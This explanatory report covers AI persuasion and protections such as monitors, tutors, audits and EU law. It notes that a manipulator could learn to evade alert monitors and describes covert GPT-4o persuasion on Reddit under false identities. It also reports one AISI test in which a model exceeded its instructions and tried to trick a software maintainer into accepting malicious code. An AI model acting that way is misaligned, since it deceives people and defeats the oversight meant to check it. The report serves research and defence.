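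Even accurate alerts may become less effective with repetition. Research on computer security has found that people stop noticing warnings they see often, although varying a warning's appearance slows this. People also disregard warnings more when they appear in the middle of a task. DISARM therefore interrupted users only once and made later explanations optional. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people would still respond after a month of alerts, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the same doubt about their disclosure.

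People may ignore alerts, or they may keep talking to a manipulative chatbot because the alerts make them feel safe. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* calls the second danger a "protective honeypot". Sometimes the best protection is to leave, but neither the DISARM nor the AI Watchdog experiment could measure whether alerts persuade people to do so, because both kept people in conversations of a set minimum or fixed length.

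### Trusting the monitor

With a live monitor, people also have to judge when to trust a second AI. People with a warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, though it had sometimes steered them away from good advice. They may also assume a message is safe when the warden raises no alert. A manipulator who learned to avoid triggering alerts could then be more persuasive than if there were no monitor.

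The monitor could also steer users. *AI Watchdog* acknowledges that its alerts are structurally "a second layer of persuasion" and calls for independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot. The monitor must read every message, and over time it could identify which users are easiest to influence. The designers recommend running it on the user's own device so that no other company receives the conversations. Their prototype used a model that anyone can download, but it ran on the researchers' server.

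People may also come to depend on the monitor. Rani and colleagues suspected that their participants had come to rely on a chatbot that helped them judge news. To test whether live alerts have the same effect, researchers could give people a monitor for several weeks, switch it off without notice, and compare how they and people who never had a monitor handle a manipulative chatbot.

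## Cost, reach and growth on each side

A monitor does nothing for people who never switch it on, and a persuasive chatbot changes nobody's mind if nobody will talk to it. The total effect is roughly a product of four terms:

people changed = audience × share reached × effect × share that lasts

The audience is everyone the persuader hopes to influence, and the effect is the net share of those reached who change sides. The last term is how much of that change remains when it matters, for example on polling day. Because the four terms are multiplied, one tiny value can make the result small even if the other three are large. Most of the experiments described so far measured the effect on people who were paid to take part, which guaranteed the reach.

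### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In a study of 3,160 participants, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested hiding persuasion inside an assistant people already use, which looks like an easy way to reach everyone. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

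Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

The true covert effect may be zero. If each of the three groups had about 1,050 people, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.044 standard deviations between any two. Adjusting for people's initial opinions might halve that. By this rough calculation, the result is consistent with any true effect from zero to about 0.08 standard deviations, and even 0.08 is less than a quarter of the overt effect.

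The covert chatbot had to wait for users to bring up a relevant subject, which they rarely do when they mostly want help with recipes and spreadsheets. The result therefore shows that covert arguments achieve little in ordinary use, at least on one policy over eight weeks, but they may still work when people hear them. An operator could tell the chatbot to raise the subject itself, but users might then notice. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an overt conversation.

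A small effect on everyone can change more people than a large effect on a few. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 1% of them accept an overt conversation. Those conversations would change 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.21 = 2,100 people. If covert persuasion moves the whole million by 1 point, it would change 10,000. The overt approach would change more people only if more than about 5% of users accepted. But the 10,000 is much less certain than the 2,100, since the covert effect could be zero or twice as large.

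These totals leave out the last term. If the overt conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' levers study, where 36% to 42% remained after a month, its total of 2,100 would fall to between 760 and 880. A covert persuader can keep repeating its case, although eight weeks of repetition had little effect here.

### The same calculation for a tutor

A lesson makes a difference only if the learner later meets an attack that would have worked, so a tutor's total has more terms:

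people protected = audience × share taught × share who meet the attack × attack's effect × protection share × share that lasts

Suppose that 1% of the same million users take a lesson, that all of these learners later have the overt conversation, and that the lesson halves the conversation's effect. Ignoring decay, the tutor protects 10,000 × 0.21 × 0.5 = 1,050 people. If only one learner in ten has the conversation, the tutor protects 105.

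Correcting false beliefs avoids some of this waste because it can wait until people hold the belief. But someone who already believes a rumour has less reason to seek out a chatbot that will argue against it. A warning that appears automatically in every chat window reaches the same people the persuader reaches, without their having to seek it out. That reach could make up for a modest effect on each person, but a manipulator who runs the chatbot would leave the warning out.

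### How many people take up the offer

The 1% in these examples is realistic. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the adverts, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. A political campaign might get a lower response, because these adverts came from a university and people tend to respond better to universities than to other sponsors.

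Campaigns have also used chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, did so despite being "personally pretty against AI," as the candidate told CBS News. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026), but uptake can be much lower. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That makes 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters targeted.

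A tutor that recruits through adverts or texts faces the same problem, and an invitation to practise defending one's beliefs may not be very tempting. Fact-checking bots on social media have an advantage because people call on them when they doubt something. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to two such bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day. Most seemed to come from real doubt, though some users tagged the bot just to mock whoever wrote the post.

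The bots' accuracy is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other. On 188 posts, Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers' verdicts matched each other's 59.3% of the time. People who asked Grok for fact-checks leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic, so demand for AI fact-checks comes from both parties.

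More than a million requests shows that many people will use AI protection on a platform they already use, but not how many beliefs changed. *Fact-check?* also describes an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people on X use the bot, did not measure whether they trusted its answers. People who ask for a check are already suspicious, and those who believe a false post straight away may never ask.

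Ordinary assistants have a much larger audience. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey question. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, the Princeton University project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same questions with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations both on and off. With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party.

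ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary, and the project did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. A slant towards the user's own party would also entrench views more than change them. But people get such answers without having to accept an invitation, so even a very small effect could reach a large part of the electorate.

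### What it costs to change a mind

Chen and colleagues' study also produced the best-known estimate of what AI persuasion costs. In a survey experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks.

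To estimate how a video would do in a real campaign, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect in the survey would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advert they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for the video but assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect. The last column of the table applies the median answer to both instead.

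| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Published cost per persuaded voter | Cost if both keep 14% of their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert without payment | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The ranking depends almost entirely on that assumption. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, the video is cheaper if it keeps more than about 2% of its own. Someone typing replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start, so the chatbot should lose less of its effect. But it would probably lose some, because the researchers found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than paid survey participants. Newer models would lower the chatbot's costs. In the same team's later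 comparison with campaign adverts, LLMs raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, which would cut the cost by about a third if the same share of the effect lasted.

Running Claude cost about five cents per conversation, and almost all the rest of the money was spent on getting someone to talk to it. Cheaper AI would therefore do little to lower the cost of persuasion or teaching.

The cheapest method, which uses the survey company Prolific, also has the smallest audience. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and Chen and colleagues estimate that talking to all of them would gain 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

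These prices also allow a rough estimate of what a tutor costs per person protected. If adverts bring in learners for $3.68 each, every learner later meets an attack that changes 21% of people, and the lesson halves the attack's effect, the cost is about $35. If only one learner in ten meets the attack, it is about $350, and it would rise further as the lesson's effect fades. A manipulator can concentrate on people likely to act on the message, but the tutor's operator has to pay for many lessons that turn out not to be needed.

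### Is AI persuasion weak outside experiments?

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trusted source. In the 2026 midterms, US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had worked.

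Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns. OpenAI's first report on campaigns that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they reached real audiences. Many campaigns used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon makes a similar argument about attention and adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder. Simon expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion "for good and ill", so they would also hold back a chatbot that helped people quit smoking.

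The election results are the weakest part of this case. Experiments on conversations give no reason to expect adverts made with AI to work better than other adverts, and polls can miss for many reasons. Even if AI canvassing worked, its effect would be too small to see. If 1.7% of targeted voters reply and every reply leads to a conversation as effective as Kalla's overt one, average opinion among all targeted voters shifts by 0.36 points. The midterms are consistent with chatbots that are very persuasive in conversation but rarely get voters to talk to them, which is close to Tadepalli's explanation. The influence campaigns are better evidence, but the reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and the first dates from 2024, when models were weaker.

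AI has also persuaded people outside paid studies. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o write comments there under false identities, including a trauma counsellor. Its comments changed people's minds more often than those of about 98% of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had placed GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. Linch considers the Reddit experiment unethical but more realistic for that reason, since real manipulators would lie too. However, these readers had asked for counterarguments, so the experiment is strong evidence that AI can persuade people who read its arguments, but weak evidence of how many people it could reach.

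AI can also affect what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that it has won real donations and petition signatures, though again from people who had agreed to chat. Linch weighs all this and still guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. One reason, given in a later essay, Linch (2026), *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, is that industries built on persuasion seem to have adopted LLMs no faster than other office work has. If AI were clearly better at persuading people, these industries would have good reason to move faster.

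The best reply may be that some manipulators don't need a large audience. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists real cases. State-linked groups, for example, have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. In one of AISI's own tests, a model went beyond its instructions and tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Maintainers read strangers' proposals as part of their work, so such an attacker already has their attention, and one success could affect everyone who uses the software. AISI acknowledges that these examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

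Linch also argues in a later essay that AI persuasion could soon exceed the best human ability. The essay focuses on abilities such as sustaining relationships and building movements, which a single text conversation hardly tests. Kalla's experiment lasted long enough to begin testing sustained influence, but its chatbot slipped in arguments about one policy and did not try to become anyone's trusted friend. For now, the evidence supports the sceptics on mass political persuasion, but it is much less reassuring about scams and other deception aimed at a few well-placed people.

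### Do better models protect better?

Larger models were more persuasive in the levers study. But none of the protection experiments described here varied the strength of the tutor while keeping the attack the same, so they don't show whether stronger tutors protect people better.

Researchers have tested debunking with several models, which gives some indication of whether it improves with newer ones. GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12 to 17 points in the two main studies from 2024, and Costello and colleagues later got about 13 points from the much newer GPT-5.2. These results don't show a steady rise, but the participants and their theories differed, so this isn't evidence that the effect has reached a ceiling.

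The three kinds of protection may improve at different rates. A stronger model should find better evidence, so corrections could improve along with persuasion. Alerts should improve if detection does, though they have to keep up with subtler manipulators. Teaching may gain the least, because a better model doesn't change how much effort a learner makes or how much they remember a month later.

Theory gives some idea of why more computing power helps a persuader at all. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, imagines someone who holds a set of true facts and reveals only some of them. The persuader wants to find a selection R that raises the listener's belief in a claim E to at least some level p:

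π(E | R) ≥ p

Here π(E | R) is the probability the listener gives to E after hearing the facts in R. The facts can't be ranked from strongest to weakest, because each one can change what the others mean. A suspect's presence near a crime scene looks damning until the listener learns that the suspect works next door. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion possible selections.

Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. A listener can therefore quickly check whether a given selection of facts is convincing, but nobody knows a method that always finds a convincing selection quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checking offers the listener limited protection, because the listener learns only that the selected facts support the claim, not whether the omitted facts would support the opposite.

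An AI tutor or monitor could do a similar search for those missing facts on the listener's behalf, so more computing power should help both sides. Wojtowicz's result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't predict which side gains more. Wojtowicz also notes that cherry-picking is often easy. A persuader who only needs to mislead may not have to search hard.

### Could protection spread from person to person?

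If false beliefs spread like contagious diseases, low uptake might matter less, because inoculation could also protect people who never receive it. When enough people are immune to a disease, it runs out of people to infect, and even those who aren't vaccinated are safe.

Let R now stand for the number of people each believer would convince if nobody had any protection. Suppose that a lesson blocks a fraction e of attempts to convince those who take it, and that a share v of the population takes it. Each believer then convinces R × (1 − e × v) others. The belief dies out if that number falls below 1, so the share who need the lesson is:

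v = (1 − 1/R) / e

If R is 1.5 and the lesson blocks half of all attempts (e = 0.5), the threshold is 0.333 / 0.5, so about 67% of the population would need the lesson. If the lesson blocks only 30% of attempts, the threshold is 111%, so the lesson could slow the belief's spread but not stop it, even if everyone took it. Decay makes this harder, since a lesson that initially blocks 50% of attempts and loses half its strength then blocks only 25%, below the 33% needed even with full coverage.

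An uptake of 1% is far too low for herd immunity. With e at 0.5, it would lower R only from 1.5 to about 1.49. Herd immunity is realistic only for beliefs that would barely spread even without the lesson. If R were 1.05, about 10% of people would need the lesson.

Beliefs may not spread like infections. A person can catch a virus from one contact, but may accept a strange claim only after hearing it from several friends. People also drop beliefs and pick them up again. Learners may cluster in the same social circles, leaving other circles unprotected.

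The bigger problem is that a chatbot can talk to each person directly, without relying on believers to pass the message on, so protecting someone's friends doesn't stop it from reaching that person. The same is true of a celebrity with millions of followers. Herd immunity could still limit the spread if the people the chatbot persuades go on to persuade others.

In Costello and colleagues' test with mock social media posts, promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect, while debunking one had a large effect. If real posts follow that pattern, each believer persuades few others, and corrections might spread further than the theories do. The Bihar course is better evidence that protection can spread, because it also improved the discernment of participants' parents. Nobody measured whether the effect spread beyond the family.

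### New attacks and new content

Manipulators can respond to whatever a tutor teaches. If people learn to look for invented evidence, a manipulator can use true but selective facts instead. If they learn the six techniques in *Bad News*, a manipulator can use a different one. A manipulator can change a chatbot's instructions in minutes. A developer can update an AI tutor just as quickly, but the tutor then has to reach the people it has already taught and give them another lesson.

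This favours general skills. The gains from the Bihar course carried over from health to politics, but the students faced no opponents who had adapted their methods to defeat the course.

Some habits should hold up better because they don't depend on judging the argument. A fake trauma counsellor on Reddit could use sound logic and accurate statistics, and a reader who checked both would still be deceived about who was speaking. Confirming an identity through a separate channel works however persuasive the message is, and so does requiring two people to approve any change to software. These routines suit scams and workplace deception well but do little for political opinions, which people can't settle with a phone call.

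Honest writers and publishers will adapt too, not always helpfully. About 10% of people worldwide now use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier, according to figures cited by Liu and Zhu (2026) in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*. They use game theory to work out how publishers would respond to an AI that gives readers a balanced summary.

In their model, publishers have limited space, which they can fill with information that everyone values, such as whether a new plant-based food is safe, or information that matters to a particular audience, such as how well the food fits a sustainable lifestyle. An unreliable AI changes nothing. A somewhat more reliable one forces publishers to lower their prices but attracts none of their readers. Once the AI is reliable enough, each publisher's least well-matched readers switch to it. Publishers then have less reason to appeal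 to everyone and devote more of their space to what their remaining readers care about.

The effect grows as the AI becomes more reliable and shrinks when more publishers compete. If the AI depends on publishers for its information, publishers have another reason to cut back on information everyone values, because supplying it strengthens a rival. People who rely on the AI may therefore become better informed, while those who stay with their usual sources get narrower coverage.

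"Polarised" here means that publishers in the model become more specialised, without taking more extreme positions or printing falsehoods. Liu and Zhu assume that readers want information to help them make decisions, which leaves out people who read the news mainly to hear that their side is right. The model's prediction still needs testing, though some of its conditions are already in place. In one field experiment that Liu and Zhu cite, Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%, and other research has found publishers restricting LLMs' access to their content.

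## Who gets to use persuasive AI and who gets protection

Almost anyone can get access to a persuasive chatbot. Users differ mainly in how many people they can reach with it and in what stops them from misusing it. Protection reaches people less evenly, because a school system, a platform or a public agency first has to decide to offer it.

### Customers and open-weight models

An ordinary customer needs only an account and a written instruction to use AI for persuasion. Costello and colleagues got the standard GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories without technical tricks, although newer models vary widely in how readily they follow instructions to mislead people. Customers also have to accept usage rules, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks them.

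Safeguards work best when a request is plainly objectionable. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. A request for a persuasive case against a housing policy would be harder to refuse, since students, columnists and lobbyists ask for the same thing for honest reasons. Most customers are limited more by their audience than by safeguards, because they can produce any number of arguments but few people beyond their friends and followers will read them.

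Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. The developer can't stop misuse by closing a user's account, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The levers study showed that even a small model can be persuasive with the help of a reward model.

No company sees people's conversations with open-weight models, so it is hard to find out how often manipulators use them. OpenAI can see only its own customers, but its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Asking about DeepSeek doesn't prove that they used it. But the same report links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to a group that OpenAI had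 disrupted the year before, so a ban may only send a group to another company.

### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns have money, lists of voters' phone numbers and the right to persuade. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that sell campaigns chatbots trained to sound like the candidate. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News, campaigns load the chatbots with approved material and record what voters care about. They can use those records to shape later messages, so a conversation can be useful to the campaign even if it doesn't change the voter's mind.

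One supplier, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target. Another, Vector Political, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, said 5% to 10% of people respond. Both rates could be right if many voters received several texts, or if the firm doesn't count every reply as a conversation.

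These figures come from a seller and show only that campaigns use the tool. To find out whether it wins votes, a campaign would have to text a randomly chosen group of voters and compare them with the rest.

California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may adopt a similar rule. These rules may not protect voters much, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a chatbot was just as persuasive with an AI label.

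Fear of embarrassment may hold campaigns back more than the law does. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressives, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, because a chatbot speaking as the candidate might give false information or a voter might goad it into saying something horrific. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, thinks Democrats hesitate because of AI's environmental footprint and its effect on workers. If so, the parties may have fairly equal access to the technology but use it unequally. Outsiders can't easily check this, because many campaigns prefer not to reveal that they use AI.

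### The Russian and Iranian fronts

Covert operators ignore disclosure rules. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT, one from Russia and one from Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators used VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from.

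The Russian operators appear to have controlled a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, fronted by an invented woman named Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings.

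*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a clip that the group released during protests in Bolivia in May. In the clip, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, help with pitches to editors, and write batches of social media comments. The comments drew few likes or replies.

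OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian campaign 4 on its six-point impact scale. Earlier campaigns rarely scored above 2. The new ratings weaken Tadepalli's argument that such campaigns reach almost nobody. But they reflect how far a story spread, not how many people believed it, and OpenAI judged spread partly by whether the story prompted fact-checks and official denials.

Much of the reach also came from people. The Russian front's local staff wrote most of its published research, and real editors accepted the Iranian articles. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helped such groups write more and translate better, but didn't help them get their work in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). The two later campaigns solved that problem by traditional means. OpenAI compared them to influence operations from before AI, with AI making "some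 of the workflows easier".

### The companies that own the chatbots

AI companies already have an audience they could persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies also train the models, write their instructions and can use new models before anyone else.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. A campaign or lobbying firm with the best model might then beat a rival that has a stronger case. How serious this is depends on the gap between their models. If both sides have similar chatbots, their efforts may largely cancel out.

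A company can also change what its chatbot tells all its users at the same time. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. The change was clumsy enough for users to notice straight away, and no one has measured whether it altered anyone's opinion. A subtler slant would be harder to spot, but Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests it might have little effect in ordinary use.

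Company owners who use a chatbot to manipulate people risk losing customers and staff if they are caught, and they face regulators. But outsiders have few ways to catch them, because outsiders usually can't see a chatbot's instructions or compare the answers it gives to millions of different users.

### National school programmes

Schools can reach people who would never sign up for a lesson on manipulation. Singer (2026) describes governments racing to adopt AI in education. Microsoft promised AI software and courses for over 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kazakh company arranged for 165,000 educators to get ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities. xAI (2025) announced it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students in El Salvador within two years.

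Announcing a programme doesn't show that people use it. In April 2026, Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* still described the Salvadoran programme by the number of children it was expected to reach. There is more evidence from Kazakhstan, where 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*. That is about 34 prompts per teacher, but it doesn't show what their students gained. Armenia's public schools could use ChatGPT Edu from the 2026–27 school year, according to PAN.am's *Armenian public schools gain access to ChatGPT Edu* (2026).

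Most of these programmes help with teaching and learning in general, so they count as protection only loosely. Lessons about AI itself come closer to protection. The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026) reports that many American schools use such lessons to help children see chatbots' flaws.

Estonia's AI Leap is the best-documented programme. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes an app that runs on ChatGPT but guides students to find answers themselves. If a student asks for an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

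The pilot year covers all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, on a budget of €4 million. That is roughly €160 per person, including teacher training and research. Students got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of all students in the programme.

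People's opinions of the app are mixed. About 900 students tested an early version, and Apolitical reports that they liked being asked questions. But *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's report on AI in education, gives an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. The share of critics was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share of enthusiasts. A low score doesn't prove that the app fails, because a tutor that withholds answers may annoy students it teaches well. OpenAI accepts that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

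The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to test whether students learn more. The trial will track outcomes such as motivation, persistence and self-regulation. Even a good result wouldn't show that students had become harder to manipulate. To test that, researchers would have to expose them to a misleading argument or chatbot afterwards.

Students may also benefit unequally even if every school gets the same app. *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026), an Estonian report from inimareng.ee, warns that AI mainly benefits students who can already manage their own learning, while others may become passive users. AI Leap also hasn't reached primary schools. Its chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme is waiting for an impact study first, according to the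 Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

### Who writes the tutor's instructions

Before each conversation, a chatbot receives system instructions that users normally don't see. Whoever writes them can protect students by telling a tutor to ask guiding questions, but can just as easily manipulate students by telling it to avoid a subject or favour a point of view.

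In Estonia, the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT together, as Thian explains in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. In *The Future Starts in This Room*, OpenAI calls this the only high school deployment in the world with an educational ChatGPT whose prompts fit national teaching and culture. OpenAI wrote the instructions for ChatGPT's general study mode itself, with advice from teachers, scientists and education experts, according to its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*.

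Even where a ministry helps write the instructions, the company controls the model. Tutoring also reveals which explanations convince a student and where the student's reasoning goes wrong, which is information a manipulator would want. This is a risk in how schools obtain tutors, not a documented abuse.

Estonia has some protections for students. Their conversations don't train the underlying model, and the law treats them as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent. But that privacy also makes it harder for a teacher or parent to notice a tutor steering students.

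The programme also tests the app continuously against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists. Apolitical's examples are all about good teaching, such as helping students plan, catch their own mistakes and explain their reasoning. A tutor could pass tests like these and still favour its maker's products or political interests.

### What published instructions and audits could change

If companies published their tutors' instructions, anyone could look for an order to favour a candidate or product. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the incident in 2025. But a model can pick up a slant in training, which its instructions won't reveal. Readers also have to trust that the published text is the text in use, and the company can change it at any time. Dated copies of every version would help, as long as an independent auditor could check them against the running system.

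An auditor can also test the tutor's behaviour directly, for example by asking for help with two essays, one for and one against stricter rules for AI companies, and comparing how hard the tutor challenges each. The auditor would have to compare wording as well as content, because wording alone can slant an answer. The auditor should run the tests from accounts that look like ordinary students' and repeat them after each update.

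OpenAI recommends that governments require independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*. OpenAI itself has a role in the Estonian trial. Researchers may need the company's help to study its app, but a company that helps evaluate its own product is not an independent judge. The trial studies learning, so an audit for slant would also need different questions.

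### People whom protection misses

Speakers of small languages can get good protection if someone pays for it. Estonian has about a million speakers, but it is supported by a state, universities and a language institute that works with AI companies to improve their models. Ivo Visak, the head of AI Leap, told Thian that safety advice needs the same local work. For example, an app that tells a distressed Estonian student to call 911 is giving the wrong number, because Estonia uses 112.

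An attacker may need only a fluent translation to mislead people, whereas a good lesson needs local facts and examples, and tests with local people. Speakers of languages without strong institutions may therefore encounter AI persuasion well before they get any protection from it. The size of this disadvantage is uncertain, because a model that speaks a language badly would also persuade poorly in it.

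Who gets protection also depends on the platform. Van der Linden and colleagues' Instagram advert reached only British users aged 18 to 34, and it could not help people who get their political news elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns in countries such as India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps like WhatsApp.

People who trust schools, health agencies or AI companies are probably the most likely to accept protection from them. Others may benefit too. In the 2024 election study, prebunking worked about equally well for Republicans and Democrats. But the participants were paid, and outside a study, people who distrust the government may ignore a government tutor that would have worked on them. Researchers could test this by offering the same lesson under the names of a ministry, a church and a sports club and comparing who signs up.

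### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

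A chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of their savings would fit this description well. One that uses selective facts to turn a voter against a candidate might not, because a changed opinion isn't obviously a significant harm. Regulators would also have to show that the technique, rather than a good argument, changed the person's decision. Randomised experiments could provide some of that evidence if regulators had access to the system.

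The ban has applied since February 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide*. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left the ban in place, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendments also banned systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Office's enforcement powers and the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot kept their start date of 2 August 2026.

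However, the amendments postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's high-risk list includes AI meant to influence how people vote and AI that evaluates students' learning. Some election chatbots and school tutors will therefore become subject to these duties 16 months later than planned.

The Act also includes an AI literacy duty, which the amendments kept in revised form, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty covers people who work with AI systems on a company's behalf, so it won't teach the public to resist manipulation.

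Companies outside Europe, including the large American developers, must follow the AI Act if they sell AI systems in Europe (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act does little to stop covert operators in Russia and doesn't protect the people they target in Bolivia. Fines for breaking its bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they will deter manipulation only if regulators can detect it.

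### Who pays for protection

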